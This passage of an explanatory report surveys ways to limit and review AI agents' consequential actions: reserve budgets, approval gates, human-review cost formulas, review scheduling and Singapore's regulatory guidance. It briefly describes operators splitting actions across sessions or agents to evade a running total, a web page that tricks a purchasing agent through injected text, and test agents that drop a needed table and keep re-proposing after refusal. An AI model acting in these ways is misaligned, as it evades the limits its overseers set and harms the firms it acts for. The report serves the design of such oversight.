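To close the gap, Chen bases the reserve on *E*, the total paid to one customer of one merchant within a set period:

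total reserve = 1.5 × (*E* − 50), or zero if *E* is below 50

The charge for each new coupon is the increase in this total. The first coupon is free and the other nine cost 75 each, which again makes 675. The intermediate amounts cancel, so the total charge is the same however the agent divides the $500.

This is not quite enough, because an agent with a budget of $500 could still issue seven coupons, worth $350, before the money ran out. Chen therefore has the software price the whole bundle before releasing any of it. This works only if the software recognises that the coupons form a bundle. If the agent proposes them one at a time over an afternoon, the first seven may be issued before anyone knows there will be ten.

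An agent's operator can also try to avoid the running total by opening a new session, using a second agent or relabelling the payment. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proves that this saves nothing if the contract adds up all exposure under common control. The proof assumes that the insurer can see who controls what, which may be the hardest part in practice.

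Popov's *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?* recommends the same rule for advertising. In its example, an agent moves $1,000 an hour into untested advertising, and sales figures take 48 hours to arrive, so the agent has committed $48,000 before anyone sees results. Popov suggests a separate allowance for unproven spending, for example $12,000, after which the agent must show results or get new approval. Moving the money to another channel or handing it to another agent would not reset the allowance.

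### The Actuarial Action Interface

Chen's full design, the Actuarial Action Interface, sits between the agent and the tools. The agent never has the login for the database or the payment system. It can only propose an action, which fixed software then sorts into one of seven classes, each with its own safe default.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Count the rows in a table | The action itself |
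| Addition | Save an internal note | The action itself |
| Small payment, up to a fixed cap | Issue a coupon | The action itself |
| Reversible change | Update an address | Record the change without applying it |
| Destructive change | Drop a table | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above the cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
| Outside commitment | Email a customer | Refer it to a person |

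Actions in the top three classes go ahead without a reserve. If an action fits several classes, the outside commitment class takes priority, so a bank transfer that also binds a supplier goes to a person rather than into a payment draft. The cap on small payments stays the same however large the budget is.

For the other four classes, the software works in three steps. In the quote step, before anything outside the software changes, it puts the call into a standard form, estimates how much more the action could lose than its safe default, and adds a safety margin to get the reserve.

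In the bind step, the software compares the reserve with the remaining budget. If the reserve fits, the software deducts it immediately so that two agents sharing the budget cannot spend the same money. It also issues a token, a signed record that permits this one action. If the reserve does not fit, the software takes the safe default or asks a person.

In the commit step, the software carries out the action only after checking that the action, the contract and the records behind the quote are unchanged. If a colleague had paid the packaging invoice by hand in the meantime, the change in the ledger would invalidate the token, provided the software had read the ledger for its quote.

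When a call is too garbled to price, the software finds up to five actions the agent might plausibly have meant and records the highest reserve among them. Counting such calls as harmless would make unreliable models look safer than they are. In one of Chen's refund tests, the model Kimi-K2.5 produced unusable calls about 36 per cent of the time.

### Sharing out an error allowance

The probability that total losses stay within the budget depends on how often a loss can exceed its reserve. Suppose the firm accepts a 5 per cent chance that this happens at least once in ten actions. It can set each action's reserve so that the loss has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding it. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the overall chance is at most 10 × 0.5 = 5 per cent. There is therefore at least a 95 per cent chance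 that every loss stays within its reserve, which keeps total losses within the budget because total reserves cannot exceed it.

This argument does not require the errors to be independent. If one faulty price list makes all ten actions wrong, the bound still holds as long as each reserve was high enough for its own action.

Suppose a firm applies this method to the invented queue with a budget of $45,000. Refund A falls under a $500 cap and goes ahead without a reserve, so the guarantee does not cover it. For simplicity, suppose also that a mistake on B always costs $36,000, a mistake on email D always costs $8,000, and holding an action costs nothing.

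| Decision, in order of arrival | Expected loss | Smallest valid reserve | Budget available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: payment | $720 | $36,000 | $45,000 | Goes ahead |
| C: deletion | $780 | $5,000 | $9,000 | Goes ahead |
| D: email | $400 | $8,000 | $4,000 | Goes to a person |

D has the lowest expected loss of the three, but it is the only one the software holds back. If D had arrived first, the software would have allowed D and B and held back C.

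C's reserve of $5,000 is valid even though the action could lose $150,000, because the loss exceeds $5,000 only 0.4 per cent of the time, within the allowance of 0.5 per cent. The smallest valid reserve is the value at risk, which doesn't reflect the size of losses above it. The guarantee limits how often losses exceed the reserves, but not by how much. If the firm spread its 5 per cent over 100 actions, each would get 0.05 per cent, and C's reserve would rise to $150,000. Chen's own reserves can be higher than this minimum because they start from a measure that gives extra weight to large losses.

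The approach works only if the reserves are high enough. Chen warns that standard ways of setting them assume that new actions resemble past ones, which can be false when the agent changes its behaviour in response to the reserves. Chen had also not yet checked on separate data whether losses stay within reserves as often as the guarantee requires.

### What the tests found

Chen tested the design in four environments and measured the budget it needed to allow a given share of the agents' consequential actions. In most of the tests, riskier classes and larger payments count more toward that share.

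| Environment | Source of the actions | Budget to release half | Budget to release 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Simulator with 5 scenarios | 289 | 867 |
| τ-bench retail | 30 published logs | 576 | 1,079 |
| τ-bench airline | 30 published logs | 1,014 | Not reached |
| Database | 360 replayed runs from 3 models | 6,457 | Not reached |

These budgets are in Chen's reserve units, not dollars. Dropping a table, for example, needs a reserve of about 6,359 units, while the assumed loss from dropping the wrong one is $1,350. The paper is also inconsistent about the budget needed to release half of the database actions. One passage puts it above 8,000, the highest level tested, but the summary table gives 6,457. The lower number fits the rest of the data better, because the software had released 55 per cent of the actions at a budget of 8,000.

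The 22-fold range between refunds and databases reflects how high Chen set the reserves for each kind of action. It supports the sensible idea that hard-to-undo actions need larger reserves, but a firm could not use it to set a budget.

The refund simulator gives the most useful comparison, because it also counts the loss from refusing customers who deserve a refund. A fixed limit released about 75 per cent of the weighted actions and lost $287 on average, compared with $302 with no control. The interface with a budget of 700 released a similar share, 77 per cent, but lost $147. This comparison covers only five invented scenarios with assumed losses.

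Losses changed more abruptly with the budget in the database test. In the replayed runs, budgets up to 5,500 blocked every action that needed a reserve, and nothing was lost. At 6,500, the software let the agent destroy data in 53 per cent of runs, and the average loss reached $947, compared with about $1,075 without any control. The software checked only whether the budget covered the reserve for deleting a table, so it could not distinguish a mistaken deletion from a correct one.

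Chen also connected three models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, to a live test database running on Postgres, a common database program. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clear out old rows. With a budget of 500, the interface prevented the assumed loss ($1,350 for the table and $700 for the rows) in all 30 runs. The test was an easy one, because the harmful actions needed reserves of more than 5,000 and could not have fitted the budget. A call to the model also failed in one of the 30 runs.

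When the budget was 6,500, both GPT models dropped the table in all five of their runs, while DeepSeek dropped it in only two because it didn't propose the deletion in the other three. The models also differed in how often they tried again after a refusal. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 2.0 further proposals on the table task and 1.2 on the rows task, compared with 1.0 and 2.4 for GPT-4.1-mini. These differences are tentative, with only five runs per model and task, but unlike the dollar losses and budget levels, they do not depend on the assumed losses.

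### Whether the reserves are too high

The reserves in this design add up to far more than the firm is likely to lose. In the invented queue, B, C and D need $49,000 in reserves against expected losses of $1,900. Because Chen's software does not return unused reserves, an early action can use up most of the budget even if it turns out fine, and a harmless email that arrives later then has to wait for a person.

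Chen accepts that the software will block actions the firm could have afforded and calls this "the price of finite-sample reserve coverage". Whether this much blocking is reasonable depends largely on how closely the errors are linked. In the example of the 1,000 refunds, but with no cap that exempts small payments, a 5 per cent allowance shared equally leaves 0.005 per cent for each refund. Each then needs its full $400 as a reserve, or $400,000 in total. If the errors are independent, the firm has a 95 per cent chance of losing less than about $46,000, so the reserves are almost nine times what it needs. If one price list can make every refund wrong, the firm has a 10 per cent chance of losing the whole $400,000, and no smaller reserve would be enough.

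A firm that knows its errors are mostly unrelated would do better to set one reserve for the whole group. A small firm that cannot survive a large loss, or an insurer that has promised to cover one, has more reason to accept Chen's price. Either could reduce the problem by returning reserves once an action has proved harmless, for example when a supplier confirms that a payment arrived. Chen leaves adjustments based on actual losses to later work.

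### Limits on orders that have not yet gone through

Since 2011, American stockbrokers have faced a similar problem in deciding how much of a limit is used up by orders that have not yet found a buyer or seller. A broker may have thousands of these orders at an exchange at once. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the market access rule, requires brokers to apply credit or capital limits automatically before an order reaches the market. Orders count toward these limits when the broker enters them, before any trade goes through.

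A limit that counts only completed trades could react too late, because a faulty program can enter orders so quickly. The SEC describes one that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it has entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Some firms objected that this would greatly overstate their exposure, because certain trading strategies enter many orders and complete only a few. The SEC kept the rule but let brokers count an open order at less than its full value if they use a reasonable model to estimate how likely the order is to be completed. Brokers must keep checking the model's accuracy.

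An approval gate could use the same compromise. If ten $20,000 payments are waiting and the firm usually releases 60 per cent of such payments, the gate could count them as $120,000 against its limit instead of $200,000. But the discount is based on an average, so it can be misleading when decisions are linked. If one approval releases all ten payments, the exposure is $200,000.

The SEC also addresses limits that several systems share. A broker with a $1 million limit for a customer who trades on five exchanges can set a limit of $200,000 at each. It cannot then use the customer's low trading on some exchanges to justify raising the limit on another. A firm could divide a budget among agents in five departments in the same way, and their gates would not need to communicate. But one department may run out while another has money to spare. Chen's single shared budget avoids that problem, but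 every gate has to check and update the same record.

Other brokers have fallen short of the rule since Knight Capital did. In its guidance page *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which supervises American brokers, still lists missing order limits and capital thresholds among the failings it finds.

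## When a human review is worth its cost

Limits and reserves can stop a pending decision, but a person then has to look at it, and that person's time costs money. A review is worth having when the loss it prevents on average exceeds everything it costs:

probability of error × catch rate × loss if wrong > reviewer's time + cost of delay + cost of false rejections

The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer recognises and stops. A false rejection is a good decision that the reviewer stops. The avoided loss is the left side of the formula.

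### Break-even points

Suppose a reviewer costs $1 a minute and, for now, that this time is the only cost. The break-even probability of error is the cost of the review divided by the product of the catch rate and the loss if the decision is wrong. Above that probability, the review pays for itself. The catch rates below are assumptions.

| | B: payment to changed bank details | A: refund |
|---|---|---|
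| Reviewer's time | 15 minutes, $15 | 2 minutes, $2 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 90% |
| Loss if wrong | $36,000 | $400 |
| Break-even probability of error | 0.05% | 0.56% |
| Estimated probability of error | 2% | 10% |
| Avoided loss | $576 | $36 |

Both reviews are easily worth their cost. The payment review takes over seven times as long as the refund review, but the error rate needed to justify it is less than a tenth as high.

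For large payments, a firm can rarely show that a review is unnecessary. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need about 5,800 error-free decisions to be confident that the error rate is below B's break-even point.

Delay can cost far more than the reviewer's time. If B waits in a queue until it misses today's payment run, the supplier charges a $300 late fee, and the chance of error at which a review breaks even rises from 0.05 to about 1.1 per cent. B's 2 per cent chance of error still justifies a review, but a 0.5 per cent chance on a similar payment would not. Checking such payments earlier in the day may be the cheapest way to avoid the fee.

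False rejections matter most when errors are rare, because the reviewer then sees many good decisions for each bad one. Suppose reviewers refuse 5 per cent of valid refunds, and each of these refusals costs $30 in complaints. The break-even error rate for a $400 refund then rises from 0.56 to 0.97 per cent. This calculation treats the withheld $400 as money the firm still owes the customer, because counting it as a saving would favour reviewers who refuse everything.

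### Holding a decision without a review

The formula compares the cost of a review with the cost of letting the decision through. A firm can also take the safe default without asking anyone, which sometimes costs less than either.

Wang and colleagues trace this third choice to the "reject option" in Chow's 1970 paper on recognition errors, which lets a system decline to classify an item when the expected loss from misclassifying it is greater than the loss from declining. For decision B, holding the payment until tomorrow costs $300 and a wrong payment costs $36,000, so holding has the lower expected cost when the probability of error is above 0.83 per cent ($300 ÷ $36,000).

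At 2 per cent, the firm has these choices, assuming that the supplier charges the late fee whenever the firm holds the payment, that the reviewer can finish today, and that there are no false rejections:

| Choice | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now | 2% × $36,000 | $720 |
| Hold until tomorrow | Late fee | $300 |
| Check today, then pay or hold | $15 + 1.6% × $300 + 0.4% × $36,000 | $164 |

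The 1.6 per cent is the chance that the account belongs to a thief and the reviewer notices. The 0.4 per cent is the chance that it belongs to a thief and the reviewer doesn't notice.

Human review is the best choice, but it saves only $136 compared with holding the payment, which a sensible firm would do without a reviewer. The simple formula gives a saving of about $560 because it compares review with paying now.

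Wang and colleagues credit Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information for the general principle that information is worth something only if it can change what someone does. Without checking B, the firm can hold the payment and pay a $300 late fee. A perfect check would save that fee except in the 2 per cent of cases that are fraud, so it would be worth at most $294.

If B's probability of error were 10 per cent, the check would be worthless because the firm would hold the payment whatever the reviewer found. Even if the reviewer found nothing wrong, the probability of error would fall only to about 2.2 per cent, leaving an expected loss of about $780. With these numbers, the 15-minute check is the cheapest choice only when the probability of error is between about 0.05 and 3.8 per cent.

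Wang and colleagues prove that a check can't be valued by how much it "reduces the risk" of an action if the firm will take the action whatever the check finds. Checking B has a 98.4 per cent chance of lowering the probability of fraud to 0.41 per cent and a 1.6 per cent chance of raising it to 100 per cent. The average is still 2 per cent, so a firm that pays regardless still loses $720 on average, plus the cost of the check.

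### Deciding which facts to check

Wang and colleagues built these ideas into software called AMV-Guard, which decides whether an agent should verify the stored facts behind an action, such as a customer's address. A sixty-day-old address may be good enough for mailing routine documents but worth confirming before shipping something valuable. The checks are automated queries with a known price and reliability. The reasoning applies to human reviews too, but the experiments did not involve human reviewers.

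The best choice depends on the possible loss as well as on how doubtful the address is, so a score for doubt alone is not enough. Suppose B's probability of error stays at 2 per cent and holding it still costs $300. If a mistake would cost less than about $1,240, the firm should pay without checking. Between that and about $70,000, it should check. Above $70,000, it should hold the payment without the 15-minute check, because the reviewer misses one error in five and a missed error would now cost too much. Larger payments usually get more scrutiny, but one this large needs a better check. A perfect check would be worth its $15 cost however large the loss.

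AMV-Guard applies two limits before it allows an action. The expected loss must be no higher than a set amount, δ, or than the cost of declining. The chance of losing more than δ must also be no higher than a second limit, ε.

Suppose δ is $5,000, ε is 1 per cent, and declining costs $1,000. Decision C, the table deletion, passes because its expected loss is $780 and it has a 0.4 per cent chance of losing more than $5,000. Decision B has a lower expected loss, $720, but fails because it has a 2 per cent chance of losing more than $5,000. The second limit is useful for a firm that cannot afford frequent large losses, but like value at risk, it doesn't measure how far those losses exceed the threshold.

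AMV-Guard then calculates what each available check is worth:

value of a check = cost of the best permitted choice now − (price of the check + average cost of the best permitted choice afterwards)

The agent runs the check with the highest positive value, updates its probabilities and recalculates. When no check is worth its price, the agent proceeds or declines.

AMV-Guard considers pairs of checks as well as single checks, because two checks can be useful together even when each seems useless alone. For example, if a payment is safe only when both the account and the delivery are genuine, confirming just one may leave too much risk to make the payment. On the development set of ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools, considering pairs raised the share of safe actions that AMV-Guard allowed from 17 to 100 per cent.

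### Results of the simulated checks

In the main test, Wang and colleagues let an agent store facts, secretly changed some of them, and froze the first consequential action the agent then proposed. They ran 640 cases three times each. The checking costs are in the simulator's units, not dollars.

| Method | Cases with a harmful action let through | Average checking cost | Cases in which an approved action went ahead |
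|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
| AMV-Static, which does not adapt to results | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

AMV-Guard's checks cost a third less than the static version's, and it still allowed every safe action. Checking everything cost more and let through many harmful actions, so a gate also needs criteria for declining an action. The harmful actions probably got through because some facts could not be verified and some checks gave wrong answers.

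Two-thirds of the proposed actions in this test were harmful, compared with the 2 per cent assumed for B. When so many actions are harmful, frequent refusals cost little and checks often find a problem, so a firm should not expect the same savings from an agent that is usually right.

The zero also covers only errors in the stored facts, not the 40 cases in which the agent misunderstood the request or chose the wrong action. Harm from all causes occurred in 7.0 per cent of cases.

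In a separate experiment, the team changed only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8 per cent of the medium ones and 62.8 per cent of the high ones. No harmful action went ahead in the high-loss cases, compared with 64.2 per cent under a version that ignored the loss. This shows the software responds to the dollar figure as intended, but the experiment's design guaranteed that the figure was correct.

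The results were weaker on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. AMV-Guard cut checking costs by 21 per cent compared with the static version, but it let through harmful actions in 7.9 per cent of cases and completed only 28 per cent of tasks. An agent with no checks completed 35.5 per cent of tasks and took harmful actions in 19 per cent of cases. The test had only 100 tasks, so these differences are uncertain.

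### The best share of actions to leave unreviewed

Some firms set a review rate for a whole agent, such as one action in five. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a formula for the average cost per action:

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*)

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of one review, and *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The factor β describes how much errors spread when other actions also go unreviewed. In the book's example, text on a supplier's web page tricks a purchasing agent into ignoring a rival supplier, and the agent places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review.

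The cost is lowest where its slope is zero, so −*c* + *h* + 2β*ha* = 0, which gives:

*a** = (*c* − *h*) ÷ (2β*h*)

If the result is above 1, the firm should review nothing, and if it is below 0, it should review everything.

Darapaneni and colleagues work three examples with β at 1.5. They correctly find that the best unreviewed share is 0.08 when the harm is 0.8 times the cost of a review, and zero when the harm exceeds that cost. For harm at a third of the review cost, the book gives 0.78, but the formula gives 0.67. The printed answer fits a harm of 0.3 times the review cost. Using the formula's answer instead raises the share to review from about a fifth to a third.

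Full autonomy is cheapest when the expected harm *h* is below *c* ÷ (1 + 2β), which is a quarter of the review cost in these examples. If a review costs $2, a firm saves money by not reviewing actions with an expected harm below 50 cents. The book's claim that full autonomy does not pay when harm is below review cost, because errors spread, holds only above this threshold.

The model treats all actions alike, so it can show that a third of them should be reviewed, but not which third. Suppose 100 actions are waiting. Ninety have an expected loss of 20 cents each and ten have an expected loss of $6 each, which makes the average 78 cents. If errors don't spread and a review costs $2, the best policy under the model is to review nothing, and the firm loses $78 on average. With a loss estimate for each action, the firm would review the ten risky ones for $20 and lose an average of $18 on the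 others, for a total of $38. This assumes, as the model does, that reviewers catch every error.

Darapaneni and colleagues recommend a separate rate for each class of action. This would fix the example if the ten risky actions formed a class, but it would not help with refunds that look alike and differ in risk. They also acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters, so even the corrected shares are illustrations. Reviewing one action may also prevent later ones, as an early check of the purchasing agent would have done, and a calculation for a single decision can leave out that benefit.

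### How much oversight costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable cost of running an AI customer-service agent in a bank, and that running the language model makes up 20 to 25 per cent. The oversight estimate is widely repeated, but McKinsey does not explain how it measured these shares or how many banks they cover. The shares also exclude fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and maintenance.

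McKinsey's other figures allow a rough check. The firm expects risk and other specialists to review 10 to 20 per cent of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. In one example, doubling the number of new customers from 2,500 to 5,000 a year raised the agent's cost by about $5,000, or $2 for each extra customer. If 70 to 75 per cent of that paid for oversight, each review cost between $7 and $15. At $1 a minute, a review would take 7 to 15 minutes, which is plausible. But the calculation combines examples from different jobs, so it shows only that the numbers are compatible.

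Human review may make up a large share of an AI agent's cost because the model is cheap to run, so a large share does not prove that a bank reviews too much. McKinsey recommends redesigning work so that fewer cases need a person, which saves money only if the dropped reviews cost more than the losses they prevented.

Darapaneni and colleagues propose that a firm's total budget for reviews and other controls be no more than a third of expected harm. They base this on a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb about security spending, which they summarise as a ceiling of about 37 per cent of the expected loss. Applied to single decisions, the one-third limit would rule out some worthwhile reviews. A $400 refund with a 1 per cent chance of error has an expected loss of $4, so the firm could spend at most $1.33 on review, even though a $2 review that catches 90 per cent of errors would save $3.60 on average.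 Gordon and Loeb's ceiling depends on assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, and a quick check of a refund may not meet them.

### What a reviewer actually catches

The catch rate is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, because an approval records little about how the reviewer reached it. Prove AI, a company that sells tools for auditing AI, describes three ways of reviewing a money-laundering alert prepared by an agent. An analyst can investigate independently and compare conclusions, read the agent's draft looking for mistakes, or accept the draft because nothing looks wrong. The approval record is the same for all three, and it doesn't show whether the review took 20 minutes or 20 seconds.

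If a firm takes its catch rate from careful 20-minute reviews and its costs from 20-second approvals, almost every review will seem worth its cost, even when it isn't. Prove AI suggests comparing the number of approvals per hour with the firm's written procedure. If the procedure calls for an independent investigation but reviewers clear one alert every ninety seconds, they are probably not following it.

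The company also expects the quality of reviews to fall as the queue grows, and polished drafts to worsen the decline. If nine drafts in ten are right, the reviewer sees the wrong one in the same neat format, just after approving nine good ones. The company is a vendor and provides no measurements, but its argument offers a specific explanation for the approval fatigue that other designers warn about.

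Agents can still make reviews cheaper by collecting the evidence. In the earlier fraud alert on a $25,000 transfer, closing the alert had a 3 per cent chance of error and would lose $20,000 if wrong. Suppose an analyst needs 25 minutes to review it, 15 of them to gather records. If the agent gathers the records, the review costs $10 instead of $25. But if the analyst then trusts the agent's summary too much and the catch rate drops from 80 to 60 per cent, the avoided loss falls from $480 to $360, which far outweighs the $15 saved. The cheaper review saves less overall even though it has a lower break-even point, 0.08 per cent against 0.16, so a firm choosing between two kinds of review should compare what each saves after costs.

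Reviewer fatigue matters more when a check saves only slightly more than it costs. The two-minute refund check, at a 1 per cent chance of error, costs more than it saves once reviewers catch fewer than 50 per cent of errors. The 15-minute check of B would still be better than paying immediately if reviewers caught only 5 per cent of errors, although holding the payment would then be better than either.

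The exposure figure may itself affect the catch rate. People's judgments tend to shift toward a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who sees "$4,000" may look harder, as intended, but one who sees "$36" may barely look, even when the software's estimate is wrong. Suppose the software puts a forged invoice's chance of error at 0.1 per cent when it should be 5 per cent. The expected loss then appears as $36 instead of $1,800. If the low figure also cuts the catch rate from 80 to 40 per cent, the review avoids $720 of expected loss instead of $1,440.

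Showing the reason for the figure, such as "bank details changed yesterday", gives the reviewer something to check. A firm could also ask for the reviewer's own judgement before showing the figure. It could test whether the figure helps by hiding it in a random half of reviews and comparing how many errors reviewers find with and without it.

### Singapore's guidance for financial firms

*Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), a release from Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, announced draft guidelines under which financial firms would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. They would then set controls, including human oversight, in proportion to the assessed risk.

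MAS issued the final guidelines on October 7, 2026. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that they take effect in phases from October 2027, and that MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents. *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that risk assessments should consider the consequences of poor performance and the system's autonomy. Credit and insurance decisions need stricter controls, and the requirements for human control apply from October 2028.

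In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology companies published a separate framework that deals directly with agents' actions, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Fintech News Singapore says it sets out how firms can authorise an agent's actions, trigger human review and record decisions before the actions take effect. It covers agents that start payments, submit trading orders or approve credit. In *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, Rajah & Tann Asia explains that agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene, so firms need real-time safeguards to keep them within set limits.

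SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. Guidance from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media agency, adds reversibility to the factors that determine an agent's risk, along with the scope of its actions and its autonomy.

These factors resemble the inputs to an expected loss, but a bank still has to decide which actions need human review. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB suggests that a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient may need review, while assembling documents may not. These are Pan's examples, not MAS's. Pan adds that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers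 rarely change anything.

A firm can still use the review formula to work out what such a checkpoint costs. If it has to review every $400 refund and only one in 1,000 is wrong, each two-minute check costs $2 and saves 36 cents on average, so the requirement costs a net $1.64 per refund.

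## Which pending decisions to review first

There may not be time to review every pending decision that is worth reviewing. The table adds an invented review time and catch rate to each of the four decisions in the invented queue.

| Decision | Expected loss | Review time | Catch rate | Avoided loss | Avoided loss per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refund | $40 | 2 minutes | 90% | $36 | $18.00 |
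| B: payment to changed bank details | $720 | 15 minutes | 80% | $576 | $38.40 |
| C: deletion of a database table | $780 | 20 minutes | 30% | $234 | $11.70 |
| D: email conceding contract terms | $400 | 5 minutes | 60% | $240 | $48.00 |

C's catch rate is low because a reviewer can see what the table contains but may not be able to find out in 20 minutes which other programs still use it.

Suppose the reviewer has 20 minutes and works down a ranked list, skipping anything that no longer fits.

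| Ranked by | Order | Reviewed | Avoided loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | B, A, then C and D | B and A | $612 |
| Probability of error | A, D, C, B | A and D | $276 |
| Expected loss | C, B, D, A | C | $234 |
| Avoided loss per minute | D, B, A, C | D and B | $816 |

Ranking by expected loss gives the worst result here. It puts C first, and C takes up all the review time even though the reviewer would probably miss the mistake. Ranking by face value does fairly well only because the one large payment in this queue happens to be worth checking.

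Deleting the table (C) is still risky despite its low rank. If the firm first saved a copy and tested that it could restore the table, a wrong deletion would cost $5,000 on average instead of $19,500. The expected loss would fall from $780 to $200, which saves more than the review does and takes none of the reviewer's time.

The ranking also depends on what happens to decisions that nobody reviews. The table assumes that they go ahead. If the firm would instead hold B overnight and pay the late fee, reviewing it today saves only about $10 a minute, which puts B last.

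### Fitting reviews into the time available

Ranking decisions by avoided loss per minute of review doesn't always give the highest total, because half a review doesn't always give half the benefit. For example, a reviewer who gets only halfway through a phone call to a supplier has usually prevented no loss.

With 15 minutes instead of 20, the per-minute ranking selects D and then A, which avoids $276 and leaves eight minutes unused. Reviewing B alone would avoid $576. This is a knapsack problem, in which someone has to choose the most valuable set of whole items that fits in a bag. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of ranking as a shortcut for the problem, not an exact solution.

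A simple safeguard is to compare the shortcut's total with the most valuable single review that fits, and take the better one. This always gives at least half the best possible total, and here it selects B. The gap between the shortcut's total and the best possible total is also less than the value of the first review that doesn't fit, so it is small for someone who spends a whole day on two-minute refunds.

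Software can also find the exact answer by going through the decisions one at a time and recording the best total for every number of minutes up to the limit. For 300 decisions and an eight-hour day, that takes about 144,000 comparisons, which a computer does almost instantly. The estimates are a bigger source of error than the shortcut, since few firms know whether a reviewer catches 30 or 60 per cent of wrong deletions.

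### Deadlines and new arrivals

Reviewing D and B takes 20 minutes in either order. But if the payment run leaves in 18 minutes, the reviewer should start with B, because starting with D would finish B two minutes late. When all the decisions are already waiting, reviewing the one with the earliest deadline first meets every deadline if any order can. If the customer also needed an answer to D within ten minutes, no order would meet both deadlines, and the best choice would be B followed by A, for $612.

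The cost of missing a review deadline depends on what the software does when the deadline passes. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in Brazil's instant-payment system, an alert expires and the payment settles if no analyst reaches the alert during the hold period. If the software refused payments that weren't reviewed in time, the firm would pay for the delay instead.

If every decision stays on hold until someone has reviewed it, the order of review affects only the cost of waiting. Smith's rule, from 1956, divides each decision's cost of delay per minute by the minutes its review takes, and ranks the highest result first. Suppose holding a refund costs 50 cents a minute and reviewing it takes two minutes, while holding a payment costs $1.50 a minute and reviewing it takes 15. Delays cost $26.50 in total if the refund is reviewed first and $31 if the payment is.

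In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study a harder version in which several agents need information from one person. Each agent can ask, search for the answer itself or carry on with other parts of its task, and it can withdraw the question if its search succeeds. They show that scoring each agent's question separately does not always produce the best ranking, because the right question to answer first depends on everything else that is waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average 0.07 per cent above the optimum and 18 to 31 per cent lower than the costs of three common rules.

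The person in this model always answers correctly, so the model leaves out the risk of approving a mistake. Withdrawing a question would still be useful at an approval gate. If the agent finds the warehouse's delivery note while a payment is waiting, the payment may no longer need a review.

New arrivals also raise the value of a reviewer's time. *Queue & AI* (2026) models how each minute spent checking an AI output delays all the tasks behind it, so a review has to be worth more when the queue is long. The earlier break-even calculations valued a reviewer's time at $1 a minute. But in a queue that always contains refunds like A, a minute spent on something else gives up $18 of avoided loss, so C's review is not worth starting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) uses a similar approach for language models that can pass questions to busy experts. It assigns separate costs to the review and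 to time in the queue.

Suppose the reviewer starts on C when nothing else is waiting, and D arrives five minutes later. The remaining 15 minutes on C are worth $15.60 each, less than D's $48 a minute, so the reviewer should switch. If D arrives after 16 minutes, the last four minutes on C are worth $58.50 each, and the reviewer should finish. This assumes that the reviewer can pause and resume a review without losing time, which is optimistic for someone tracing a table's uses through a large system.

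### CASEL and its six responses

A gate can do more than choose which decisions a person sees. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, describe software that chooses among six responses to each tool call. It can run the call, verify it with an automated check, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), ask the user to clarify the request, send the call to a person for approval, or abstain. For each available response, it calculates:

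cost = γ × *p* × *c* + λ × computing cost + μ × interruption cost

Here *p* is the chance that the call is wrong, and *c* is the consequence if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor γ is the share of errors that remain after the response, and λ and μ set how much computing and interruptions count. In the simulation, γ is 1 for running the call directly, 0.42 for verifying it, 0.15 for running it in a sandbox, and 0.04 for asking for approval.

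Three invented calls, each with a 20 per cent chance of error, show how the formula works with the paper's basic weights.

| Call | Consequence | Run | Verify | Sandbox | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only search | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Not available | Not available |
| Reversible edit | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | Not available |
| Irreversible transfer | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.10 | Not available | 0.06 |

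CASEL chooses the cheapest response in each row, so it runs the search, tries the edit in a sandbox and sends the transfer to a person. A gate based only on the chance of error would treat all three the same way.

Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL in 20 runs of a simulation, each with a different random seed. Each run had 120,000 test actions, divided into trajectories, or jobs, of 20 actions. They counted a trajectory as harmful if it included a failed action with a consequence of 0.45 or more. All the methods in this table used the same amount of computation.

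| Method | Harmful trajectories | Average harm per trajectory | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by uncertainty | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
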